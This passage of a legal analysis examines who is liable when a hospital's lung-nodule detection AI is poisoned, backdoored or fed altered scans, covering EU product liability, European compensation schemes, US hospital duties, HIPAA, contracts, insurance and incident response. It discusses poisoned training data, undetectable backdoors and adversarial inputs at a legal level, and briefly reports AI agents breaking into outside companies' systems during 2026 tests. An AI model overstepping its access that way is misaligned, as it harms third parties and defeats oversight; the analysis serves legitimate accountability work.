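### What makes a detector defective

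Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", foreseeable use, and the effect of other products likely to be connected to it. The test concerns the expectations of the public at large, so the nodule patient's personal expectations don't matter.

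The poisoned detector in variant B fits this definition well. The patient doesn't have to classify the fault as a manufacturing or design defect, as a patient in the United States would, or show that the manufacturer was careless about its data. The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a poisoned model is identical, so a patient in Lyon could benefit from proof obtained in Hamburg.

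The manufacturer will probably argue that it sold the tool as a second reader and told radiologists to check every scan. This defence helps less in Europe than it would in an American court. A warning can't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A radiologist who searches less carefully because the tool found nothing makes a similar lapse. Still, every detector misses some nodules, and the public isn't entitled to expect one that finds them all.

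In variant A, the detector correctly reported that the altered scan showed no nodule. The patient could argue that the detector's manufacturer should have expected hospitals to connect it to an insecure archive, but a claim against the archive's maker looks stronger. Archive software is a product under the new directive whether or not it is a medical device, and a security vulnerability can be a defect.

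Suppliers can be liable too. A pre-trained model is software, so a company that sells a poisoned one is the manufacturer of a defective component. A supplier of training scans has a better defence, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its detector is liable for harm caused by the software's defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or authorised representative.

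Under Article 8, a person or organisation also counts as the manufacturer of a product if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. A hospital that retrained the detector on its own scans could fall under this rule, and would then be liable for poisoned scans even if it was not at fault.

### The hacker under Article 13

Article 13 prevents a court from reducing the manufacturer's liability because a third party also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The patient must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury. Once they have, a European court doesn't need to consider the American debate about superseding causes. The rule carries over from Article 8 of the 1985 directive, according to the new directive's correlation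 table.

Because the radiologist is also a third party, the manufacturer in variant B can't reduce what it owes by proving that a careful radiologist would have found the nodule. Afterwards, it can try to recover a share from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the award.

Variant C is harder if the manufacturer issued a patch and the hospital never installed it. Article 11 normally excuses a manufacturer that shows the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the product is defective because it lacks necessary security updates that were within the manufacturer's control. According to the preamble, the manufacturer isn't liable on this ground if the product's owner fails to install an update. The patient could respond that the defect was the flaw in the original code, and that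 the hospital's failure to install the patch was merely a third party's omission under Article 13.

Both readings are defensible. The manufacturer's reading seems stronger if the patch was easy to install and came with a clear warning, because a detector with a working patch arguably offers the safety people can expect. If the patch disrupted the hospital's other systems, or came a year after the manufacturer learned of the flaw, the patient has the better argument.

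### An attack that nobody could foresee

Article 13 helps a claimant only if the product was defective, so the manufacturer's best defence is that it wasn't. Nobody is entitled to expect software that can withstand every attack. A successful attack is evidence of a weakness, but doesn't prove that the product fell below the required level of safety.

An unforeseen attack does not necessarily excuse the manufacturer. If an intruder uses a coding error that nobody had noticed, the error was still in the product when the manufacturer sold it, and the manufacturer's ignorance is irrelevant because liability does not depend on fault. The manufacturer would need the development-risk defence in Article 11, which applies only if the defect was impossible to discover with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone. Ordinary testing can find most coding errors, and AI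 can now search code for them, so the defence would usually fail even if nobody had found the error.

In variant B, the manufacturer might cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable, but that proof doesn't cover a tool that often misses ordinary nodules. The manufacturer would have to show that no known method could have exposed the defect, and the high cost of a large enough test would not excuse it.

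Manufacturers can't claim that a weakness to adversarial inputs was undiscoverable, because researchers have known about it for years. The dispute is then about how much resistance to such inputs the public can expect under Article 7. A detector that fails against a simple, published attack is much more likely to be defective than one that fails only against a new attack.

The development-risk defence also weakens over time. Under the new directive, it takes into account what was known while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control. If researchers publish a way to detect a certain kind of poisoning in 2028, a manufacturer that can still update the tool can't rely on what was known in 2027. Countries may also restrict the defence, or continue to exclude it if their existing law already does.

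### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, a patient who has sued and presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and keep disclosure proportionate, but it can make the manufacturer compile new documents and present technical material in an understandable form. This is a considerable change in much of continental Europe, where patients have lacked the broad access to an opponent's records that American patients already have.

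In variant B, the patient would ask where the training scans came from, how the model performed in each demographic group, and whether other hospitals had reported similar misses. The manufacturer may reasonably object that a single missed nodule doesn't make the claim plausible, and the patient would probably need more evidence, such as a safety notice or a group of similar cases. Successful covert manipulation leaves few such signs, so the patients who most need disclosure may have the most difficulty obtaining it.

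The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 requires courts to presume some of these facts:

- The product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
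- Either or both of these are presumed if proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

The EU MDR's rules on unauthorised access are mandatory safety rules, and the AI Act's rules on poisoning will be too once they apply to the device. But these rules are so general that proving a breach may be almost as hard as proving a defect. A specific rule, such as a legal requirement that a product log its operation, would help claimants more. The preamble applies the presumption to a product that can't meet that requirement.

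The presumption for excessive difficulty suits the patient better than the one for obvious malfunction, because a missed nodule is less obvious than the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle. The preamble mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of complexity, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The patient's standard of proof, "likely", is lower than many national courts normally require, though the directive gives no percentage.

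The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In variant B, it could show that a clean version of the model misses this nodule too. But Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, so a patient who sues the manufacturer may still lack the hospital's logs.

For older tools, the patient needs other sources of evidence. Article 10(14) of the EU MDR may help. If a device authority has reason to believe that a device caused damage, it must, on request, help the injured patient obtain the manufacturer's documentation, although it can refuse in some cases to protect data or intellectual property.

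The new directive's time limits suit a covert attack reasonably well because the patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the party responsible. A patient who learns of the poisoning four years after the diagnosis may still have time.

### A hacked surgical robot in Danish law

In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) analyse a similar case under Danish law, in which an attacker who can't be identified with certainty interferes with a surgical robot and the patient is injured. One of the attacks they consider secretly changes the surgeon's camera view, similar to the altered scan in variant A. They wrote in January 2022, before the Commission proposed the new directive, so their product liability analysis applies to the 1985 rules and is more relevant to the tools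 now in hospitals than to those sold after 9 December.

They argue that patients can expect that surgery might fail through human error or mechanical breakdown, but not through an attack. They also think manufacturers should expect zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer, and would excuse them only if the attack was extraordinary, such as a future attack by quantum computer. This view is quite favourable to patients, but a court might well decide that people can't expect complete protection from attacks any more than from mechanical breakdowns.

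Two Danish cases illustrate the problem of proving causation. In 1939, the Supreme Court held a seller of black treacle liable because only the cattle that had eaten it died, and there was no other plausible cause. In 2003, the court rejected a claim that peat had deformed a grower's roses, even though the deformities stopped when the grower changed the peat. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect the robot patient to succeed as the cattle owner did, by ruling out other explanations. The nodule patient's position is closer to the rose grower's, because radiologists and detectors miss nodules for many ordinary reasons.

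If the patient sues for negligence instead, the manufacturer can argue that no amount of care would have stopped the attack. In a 2011 Danish case, a ship's captain had failed to keep a proper watch for pirates, but the court found no liability because the pirates would have captured the ship anyway. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja add that an attack by a terrorist group or a state could count as *force majeure*, an overwhelming event that excuses the defendant.

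A *force majeure* defence would probably not work in a claim under the new directive, because Article 11 does not list it among the exemptions and Article 3 forbids countries from giving patients less protection than the directive does. The attacker's strength could still affect how much security people were entitled to expect.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja conclude that the patient's safest and quickest option is to claim from Denmark's Patient Compensation Association rather than sue. The association investigates claims itself and pays for injuries most likely caused by a failure of technical equipment, whether or not an attacker was involved. The public authorities that run the hospitals bear the cost. The patient does not have to prove a cyberattack, but the manufacturer usually pays nothing, so the scheme gives manufacturers little reason to improve security. Rosager Ludvigsen and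 Nagaraja also warn that Denmark might change the law or its interpretation if attacks became common.

The Danish scheme should help patients in variants B and C, where the detector failed. It also compensates them if an experienced specialist would have acted differently, which covers cases where a radiologist overlooked a visible nodule. In variant A, the patient would have to persuade the association that the archive counted as failed equipment, and would still need some evidence that the nodule had been there.

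### Claims against doctors and hospitals elsewhere

France also has no-fault compensation, but with stricter conditions. A national fund pays for serious medical accidents when nobody is liable. Patients usually qualify if they have a permanent impairment of more than 24%, though a long absence from work can also be enough. The accident must result directly from prevention, diagnosis or care, and its consequences must be abnormal for someone in the patient's condition. A missed cancer does not easily meet these conditions, because the harm comes from the disease.

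A French patient may do better by suing a public hospital. French administrative courts have held public hospitals liable when their equipment fails, even when the hospitals were not at fault. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this rule in a case about a heated mattress that had burned a 13-year-old during surgery. Whether the rule extends to diagnostic software is unclear, but a poisoned detector would be a good test case. If the patient proves fault instead, French courts can award part of the damages for a lost chance of recovery.

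German law still requires fault but makes it easier to prove. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, a court presumes that the doctor or hospital made an error if the patient's injury came from a general treatment risk that they could fully control. Courts have applied this idea to faulty equipment and poor hygiene. The presumption fits variant C best, if the hospital had a patch and didn't install it. It is much weaker in variant B, because the hospital can't inspect the training data. In variant A, the hospital would argue that it can't fully control a criminal, and the patient would reply that the hospital could control access to the archive.

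The presumption doesn't cover the radiologist's own reading, which depends on judgement. But under another part of section 630h, the court presumes that a gross error caused the harm if it was capable of doing so. A gross error is one that no competent doctor should make, and a radiologist who signed the report without opening the scan might well have made one. The radiologist would then have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would not have helped.

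English patients have neither a general no-fault scheme nor these presumptions. They must show that the radiologist failed the *Bolam* test or that the hospital ran its systems carelessly, and that a prompt diagnosis would probably have led to a better result. The new directive doesn't apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 rules. The English patient in variant A is in one of the weakest positions in Europe, because the radiologist's reading wasn't negligent and the detector may not have been defective.

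In both the EU and the UK, patients may also be able to claim against the hospital under data protection law. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, which include a duty to protect personal data from unlawful alteration. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate, and that a hacker's involvement doesn't automatically excuse it. That case concerned fear that data would be misused, so a claim for a worsened cancer would extend the ruling considerably. Data protection may still be the patient's best argument in variant A, because the hospital would have to prove that its archive was appropriately secured.

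### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, which would have applied to users such as hospitals as well as manufacturers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

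The proposal's withdrawal leaves a gap, though probably a small one in the nodule case. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given information or advice. The radiologist made the diagnosis, so the presumption would have done little to help a claim against the radiologist or the hospital. It would have mattered more if the hospital had let the tool clear scans by itself.

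Politicians returned to the proposal after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. On 22 October, members of the European Parliament debated whether to replace it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

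Some centre-right members were also dissatisfied. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who saw gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

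Kokalari's argument doesn't settle how patients would be compensated, since the AI Act has no damages scheme and its main duties for medical devices won't apply until August 2028. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also less relevant to diagnostic software, because the new product liability directive will treat the maker of a detector much like the maker of a phone charger. Her proposal would matter more for harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. For the nodule patient, a more useful reform would make it easier to obtain evidence from the hospital and to prove that its poor security caused the harm.

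## The hospital's duties, contracts and actual practice

A US hospital may owe the nodule patient compensation for its staff's negligence or for its own. It is vicariously liable if a radiologist it employs negligently skimmed a readable scan. If the radiologist is an independent contractor, many states still hold the hospital liable when the patient reasonably believed the hospital was providing the care, a doctrine called ostensible agency. This doctrine often fits radiology cases because patients rarely choose or meet their radiologist, but a consent form that identifies the radiologists as contractors weakens the claim.

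In variant A the radiologist was not at fault for reporting an erased scan as normal, but vicarious liability also covers technicians and network engineers. The hospital could be liable, for example, if an employee carelessly left a former contractor's account open on the image archive. The patient may never learn who that employee was, so a claim based on the hospital's own duty is often more useful.

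### The hospital's own duty of care

The leading case on that duty is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football, and the emergency doctor put it in a cast that restricted the circulation. The nurses didn't check his toes often enough, nobody called in a specialist, and surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. The hospital argued that it had no power over a doctor's medical decisions, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $110,000 judgment against it.

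Pennsylvania's highest court defined the duty more fully in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), where Justice Zappala wrote for the majority. A hospital must:

- take reasonable care to maintain safe facilities and equipment
- select and retain only competent physicians
- oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
- adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care.

The hospital can't delegate this duty, so it would remain responsible even if it hired an outside firm to run its network. The patient must still show that the hospital knew or should have known of the defect or procedures that created the harm, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in causing it.

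Two justices dissented, calling this a "deep pocket theory" of liability. Courts have also had trouble applying it. In a case where a Pennsylvania hospital defeated such a claim, Judge Olson (2023) wrote that earlier decisions had created some confusion, particularly about the duty to oversee medical staff. The duty to maintain equipment, which matters more here, is easier to apply.

The claim fits variant C well if the hospital ignored a patch. A notice from the manufacturer would give the hospital actual knowledge of the flaw, and if nobody read the notice, a court could still find that the hospital should have known. Testing the patch or finding that it disrupted other systems could justify a few weeks' delay, but a hospital that can't patch a tool can still isolate it from the network or stop using it. It has the same options if the flaw is public and the manufacturer hasn't issued a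 patch. If nobody had disclosed the flaw, the claim would probably fail for lack of knowledge.

The hospital may also argue that the claim is really for malpractice, because some states cap damages in malpractice cases or require patients to file an expert's statement with the lawsuit. The patients in *Ambrose*, the microscope case, avoided malpractice rules because the software managed administrative functions. A nodule detector has a clinical function, but installing a patch takes no medical judgement, so a court could decide either way on whether malpractice rules apply.

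Knowledge is harder to prove in variant A, because the hospital almost certainly didn't know that someone had altered the scan. The patient would instead have to show that the hospital knew about the weakness the intruder used, such as shared passwords or unencrypted traffic between the scanners and the archive. The best evidence might be the hospital's own security assessment, if it listed the weakness and nobody fixed the problem.

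If a plaintiff argued that the hospital should have used digital signatures, the hospital would object that few hospitals do. Under *Darling*, what other hospitals do is relevant but not conclusive, so an expert could still testify that signatures were feasible with the hospital's scanners and archive. The hospital could also argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, but if the hospital's lapse was poor access control, that defence is about as weak as it is for a manufacturer that ignored a known flaw.

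In variants B and D, the hospital's main decisions were buying the tool and testing it. The hospital can't inspect the manufacturer's training data or private payments. It could have run the tool on its own scans with known nodules, but it would have had reason to be suspicious only if the tool missed a good many of them.

### HIPAA and altered patient data

The HIPAA Security Rule, the federal regulation on electronic health information, binds nearly all US hospitals and the vendors that handle patient data for them. Besides keeping this information private, hospitals must have policies and procedures to protect it from improper alteration or destruction. They must also assess their security risks, control access and record activity in the systems that hold the information. If an intruder erased a nodule from an archived scan, regulators would have reason to examine all of these safeguards.

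The rule also refers to electronic mechanisms, such as digital signatures, for confirming that nobody has altered data without authority. This part of the rule is "addressable", which means a hospital must adopt such a mechanism if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it isn't, the hospital must document why and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. A hospital with older scanners could therefore comply without signatures if it had considered the matter properly. A hospital that had never considered it would have a compliance problem, even if neighbouring hospitals were no better.

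HIPAA protects patient data and hardly applies to the model itself. It would not apply to poisoned training data at the manufacturer unless the manufacturer was handling patient information on a hospital's behalf. In variant C, the tool's false result enters the patient's record, so HIPAA's integrity rule arguably applies to that result.

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the first changes to the HIPAA Security Rule since 2013. According to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026), hospitals would have to scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months, run penetration tests at least every 12 months and keep an inventory of their technology. The proposal would also abolish the "addressable" category, making it harder to justify an archive with no integrity checks. The part most relevant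 to variant C is a 15-day deadline for installing available patches against critical risks.

The proposal is not yet law. In mid-2026 the government moved it to the list of long-term actions and changed the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and that hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime.

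Patients can't sue under HIPAA, which HHS and state attorneys general enforce. Some state courts let patients use it in a negligence claim as evidence of what reasonable care requires, as Connecticut's highest court did in *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014). That case was about disclosing medical records, so using HIPAA to support a claim over a worsened cancer would extend its reasoning considerably.

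### Voluntary guidance and its use in court

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include governance, privacy, data security, continuing quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. The guidance is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

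In June 2026, Digital Health Insights reported that the Joint Commission had added a voluntary certification (*Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), it assesses a hospital's governance and doesn't certify individual AI products. A hospital's certificate is therefore no evidence that its detector hasn't been poisoned.

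The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers security in more detail. The council is a coalition of healthcare organisations and companies that advises the government on threats to the sector. The guide recommends classifying each AI tool by how much harm a failure could do. Its "medium" category includes decision support where people review all outputs and clinicians make the final decision, which is how most hospitals would describe a nodule detector. The category also assumes that validation will catch errors before they do harm, but the experiments on automation bias make that doubtful. A poisoned tool could also affect many patients, which is a feature of the "high" category. For both reasons, a careful hospital would probably classify the detector as "high".

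A companion volume, the council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), covers hospital oversight of AI, including the risk of data poisoning and adversarial attacks. It suggests a dedicated AI committee for organisations with 500 or more beds, while those with fewer than 200 can give the work to an existing committee. It also recommends that boards receive regular briefings on AI security and define how much autonomy AI may have in clinical decisions.

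Neither guide is compulsory, but a hospital that adopts the governance guide is supposed to turn every "must" in it into an enforceable internal rule, and those rules can become evidence in a lawsuit. In *Darling*, the jury could consider the hospital's own bylaws along with licensing rules and accreditation standards, though none of them settled what reasonable care required. In *Thompson*, the patient argued that the hospital had failed to enforce its own rule on consulting specialists. If a hospital copies a strict patching policy from a guide and then ignores it, the patient's lawyer can use the policy as evidence against the hospital. A hospital with no policy is also at risk, because *Thompson* requires hospitals to adopt adequate rules.

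| Source | Does it bind a US hospital? | Likely use in a negligence case |
|---|---|---|
| Current HIPAA Security Rule | Yes, but patients can't enforce it | Evidence of reasonable care in some states |
| Proposed HIPAA revision | No | Weak evidence of what was feasible, which a judge might exclude |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | No | Evidence of what the profession considered sensible |
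| Joint Commission AI certification | Only as a condition of keeping the certificate | Evidence of good governance, but not that a particular tool was safe |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guides | No | Evidence that the hospital could have known of the risk and the precautions |
| The hospital's own policies | Internally | Often strong evidence, particularly if staff ignored them |

European hospitals have more binding rules, since NIS 2 already applies and the AI Act's deployer duties are due in 2028.

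### What hospitals report about their own checks

The best evidence of what US hospitals actually do comes from the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey, which had a 58% response rate, and published the results in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used data from their own health system to check the models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run these checks.

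The 2024 survey suggests some improvement, although only 51% of hospitals responded. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 71% checked all or most of their models for accuracy and another 11% checked some. For bias, 57% checked all or most of their models and 17% checked some. About 15% of respondents from these hospitals didn't know whether their hospital checked accuracy, even though the survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's technology.

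These figures may not describe nodule detectors. The 2023 and 2024 questions covered models built into the electronic health record or opened from it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses data on 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. It found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, and 73% of those got these tools only from sources other than their records vendor. The paper doesn't report whether hospitals patched the tools or tested them for tampering.

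Self-reports also can't show how good a check was. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated a detector after running it on 50 scans, or after reading the manufacturer's own validation study. Either would be much weaker than a test on several hundred local scans with known nodules. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as size and ownership to make up for hospitals that didn't respond, but this can't correct for the possibility that, among hospitals of a given size, the careful ones are more willing to answer.

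A patient's lawyer could still use the surveys to show that local testing is feasible and fairly common. The hospital's lawyer could reply that a substantial minority of hospitals don't test all their tools, and that nobody has shown that most hospitals look for poisoning.

### Who pays under the contract

A patient can sue either the hospital or the manufacturer and isn't bound by a contract between them. The contract determines whether the one that loses in court can recover the money from the other, mainly through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims.

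Stanford HAI suggests that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for errors that come from poor deployment or misuse. This division works well in variant B, where the manufacturer would pay. In variant A, the tool's output was correct for the image it received, so the hospital would probably bear the loss. In variant C, the output was wrong because the hospital failed to install a patch, so the hospital could blame the output and the manufacturer could blame the deployment. A better contract would cover security failures separately.

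| Clause | Wording that helps the hospital | Wording that leaves the hospital with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | Manufacturer covers injuries from defects, poisoned data and insecure code | Hospital covers all claims "arising from clinical use" |
| Liability cap | No cap for bodily injury or security failures | One year's fees, whatever the claim |
| Security warranty | Manufacturer vets training data and patches critical flaws by a set deadline | Software comes "as is" |
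| Updates | Manufacturer installs patches or helps test them | Manufacturer owes nothing if the hospital runs an old version |
| Logs and audits | Hospital can obtain logs, model versions and test results for several years | Manufacturer decides what to keep and disclose |

Suppose the patient in variant C wins $2 million from the hospital, and the manufacturer has promised to indemnify the hospital for security flaws. If the contract caps the manufacturer's liability at one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital still bears $1.9 million. The hospital could lose even more if it had agreed to indemnify the manufacturer for claims arising from clinical use. The patient might sue only the manufacturer and win the $2 million under strict product liability, and the manufacturer could then recover the full amount from the hospital.

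Many courts interpret an indemnity clause narrowly when a company uses it to escape the consequences of its own negligence, and courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that protect a party from its own fraud. In variant D, the manufacturer could hardly rely on a liability cap after secretly skewing its tool for money.

Sources disagree about how much a hospital can negotiate. In 2024 Stanford HAI described a buyer's market in which many developers were competing for hospital contracts. Two years later, the Health Sector Coordinating Council listed one-sided contract terms among the main risks, along with vendors that refuse to sign the data protection agreement HIPAA requires. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, also warns that vendors may resist broad indemnities. A large hospital system buying from a start-up can probably get good terms, while a rural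 hospital buying from a dominant vendor may have to accept the standard contract. A hospital can lose even well-negotiated terms if staff later click through an online agreement, so the insurance programme NSO, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, advises hospitals to negotiate an exemption from disclaimers in the terms of use.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The same week, Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over responsibility for AI agents. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him on who is responsible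 when something goes bad: "Right now it's the health system." He was talking about software that acts with some independence, so his remark applies less directly to a detector whose output a radiologist reviews.

### Gaps between insurance policies

An indemnity is worth only what the company behind it can pay, so Stanford HAI suggests that contracts require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance. The hospital also needs suitable insurance of its own. In *Darling*, the hospital argued that its liability should be capped at its insurance policy's $100,000 limit. The court rejected this argument because it would let hospitals limit what they owed by choosing how much insurance to buy.

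Malpractice insurance normally covers injuries from medical services, so it should cover a claim that a radiologist missed a visible nodule. An insurer might dispute a claim that engineers left a server unpatched by arguing that patching is not a medical service. Some malpractice and general liability policies also exclude cyber incidents. Cyber insurance pays for costs such as forensic investigation, notices to patients and lost income, but it commonly excludes bodily injury, which includes a worsened cancer. A hospital in variant A could therefore hold all of these policies and have no insurer accept the claim.

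Policy exclusions make insurance coverage less certain. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. This wording might apply to a vision-language model that writes a report on a scan, but probably not to a conventional detector that only marks nodules. Some insurers use broader exclusions that would apply to both. Many cyber policies also exclude certain attacks by foreign states, and a hospital may be unable to establish who attacked it.

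The long delay in a cancer case can also leave the hospital without insurance cover. Many malpractice policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the error happened earlier. The nodule patient could not sue until at least fourteen months after the scan, and by then the hospital may have renewed its policy with a new AI exclusion. A hospital should check for new AI exclusions at each renewal and tell its insurers promptly about a suspected manipulation, because it can lose its cover if it gives notice late.

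AI companies have also begun to buy malpractice insurance. Tanner cites Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson saw this as a possible sign that technology companies expect to share liability, at least when their products act with some autonomy.

### When a hospital suspects manipulation

Suppose a radiologist notices that the detector marked half as many nodules this month as last month, although the patients were similar. Under *Thompson*, a hospital can be liable if staff fail to report abnormalities in a patient's treatment or condition. A court would have to extend that duty slightly to cover a drop in a tool's detections, but the reasoning is similar. The hospital therefore needs someone who can receive the radiologist's report and has the authority to act on it.

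That person should stop the tool without waiting for proof of an attack. Radiologists can read scans without it, although a department that depends on it will fall behind. If the archive may be compromised, the hospital also has to cut off the intruder's access and prevent further changes to the stored scans.

The hospital should copy the model, its version number and settings, the access logs and the affected scans before anyone updates anything. IT departments usually want to install a clean version and get the system running again, but doing so before making these copies could destroy the evidence. If the manufacturer runs the tool on its own servers, the hospital should ask it in writing to preserve the same material. Scanners often keep their own copies of recent images for a short time, and in variant A one of these could be the only picture of the missing nodule. Courts can penalise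 a party that destroys evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) describes planned response guidance that calls for secure, verifiable backups of models. In variant C, the hospital could compare the running model with such a backup to see whether an intruder had replaced it. In variant B, the backup would be poisoned too, so the hospital would need a test set of scans with known nodules, or a second product, to find the fault.

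Next, the hospital should reread the scans. A hospital that performs 40 chest CTs a day would have about 17,000 from the past fourteen months, and rereading them at ten minutes each would take about 2,800 hours. It could start with patients for whom the tool reported no finding and who have had no scan since, giving priority to smokers and others at high risk. The radiologists should work without the tool. If someone altered the archive, they should use untouched copies or new scans.

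Patients shouldn't have to wait for the investigation to finish, because a few months can matter in lung cancer. HIPAA requires hospitals to notify patients of a data breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it, unless there is a low probability that the data was compromised. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify HHS within that period. A standard breach letter covers exposed information and may offer credit monitoring, but the nodule patient needs to know that the scan result may be wrong and how to get a new one.

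Variants B and D may involve no data breach, in which case HIPAA does not require notice. The obligation to tell patients then depends on medical ethics, state law and the hospital's own policies. The federal duty to report serious injuries still applies. Reporting a malfunction that has hurt nobody is voluntary but worth doing, because other hospitals may be running the same poisoned model.

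## Incidents, lawsuits and settlements

As of 6 December 2026, no case had been publicly confirmed in which someone covertly manipulated a diagnostic AI and a patient was harmed. The closest cases resemble the missed nodule in some respects. In one, a software company took money to influence doctors. In another, a man died weeks after a screening program reported his heart scan as normal. Others involve thieves who broke into a hospital's computers, patients who died during cyberattacks, and medical devices with serious flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

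### Why a case might go unrecorded

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Most publicly known cyberattacks on hospitals involve ransomware, whose operators announce themselves because they want to be paid. Someone who erases a nodule from a scan or poisons a detector's training data wants nobody to notice, and doctors can attribute a missed cancer to ordinary error.

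A case of covert manipulation would appear in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, only if someone had suspected the device. The database has problem codes for some security failures, but a manufacturer that knows only of a missed nodule would have no reason to choose one. The FDA warns against using MAUDE to work out how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the database doesn't record how often each device is used. A researcher therefore couldn't use it to show that one detector misses more nodules than its rivals.

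Other sources have different gaps. The US government's list of health data breaches records how many people were affected but not whether anyone's diagnosis changed. The nonprofit AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it mostly contains cases that somebody has already discovered. Court files are more detailed, but many claims settle on confidential terms.

Even when an attack is public, its effect on patients can be hard to establish. Claims Journal (2025) reports that healthcare organisations rarely publish data on the harm cyberattacks cause. After a 2021 attack on Ireland's hospitals, scores of patients had treatment for cancer and other serious conditions postponed, but health executives said they had no figures on specific injuries. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges Ransomware Attack Resulted in Hospital Baby Death* cites a survey of US healthcare IT and security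 staff, who don't treat patients, in which 22% believed that deaths had risen after a ransomware attack. The same article describes a federal analysis that linked hospital cyberattacks to worse outcomes during the pandemic, although no individual death had been directly attributed to an attack. Statistics of this kind can show that more patients died than expected, but they don't establish what happened to a particular patient, which an injured patient has to prove.

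New flaws also continue to appear in the systems an attacker would need to reach. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) described a November recall of widely used medical imaging software because of a critical security flaw. An intruder in variant A would look for a flaw in this kind of software, but the recall is not evidence that anyone altered a scan.

### Practice Fusion and the paid alert

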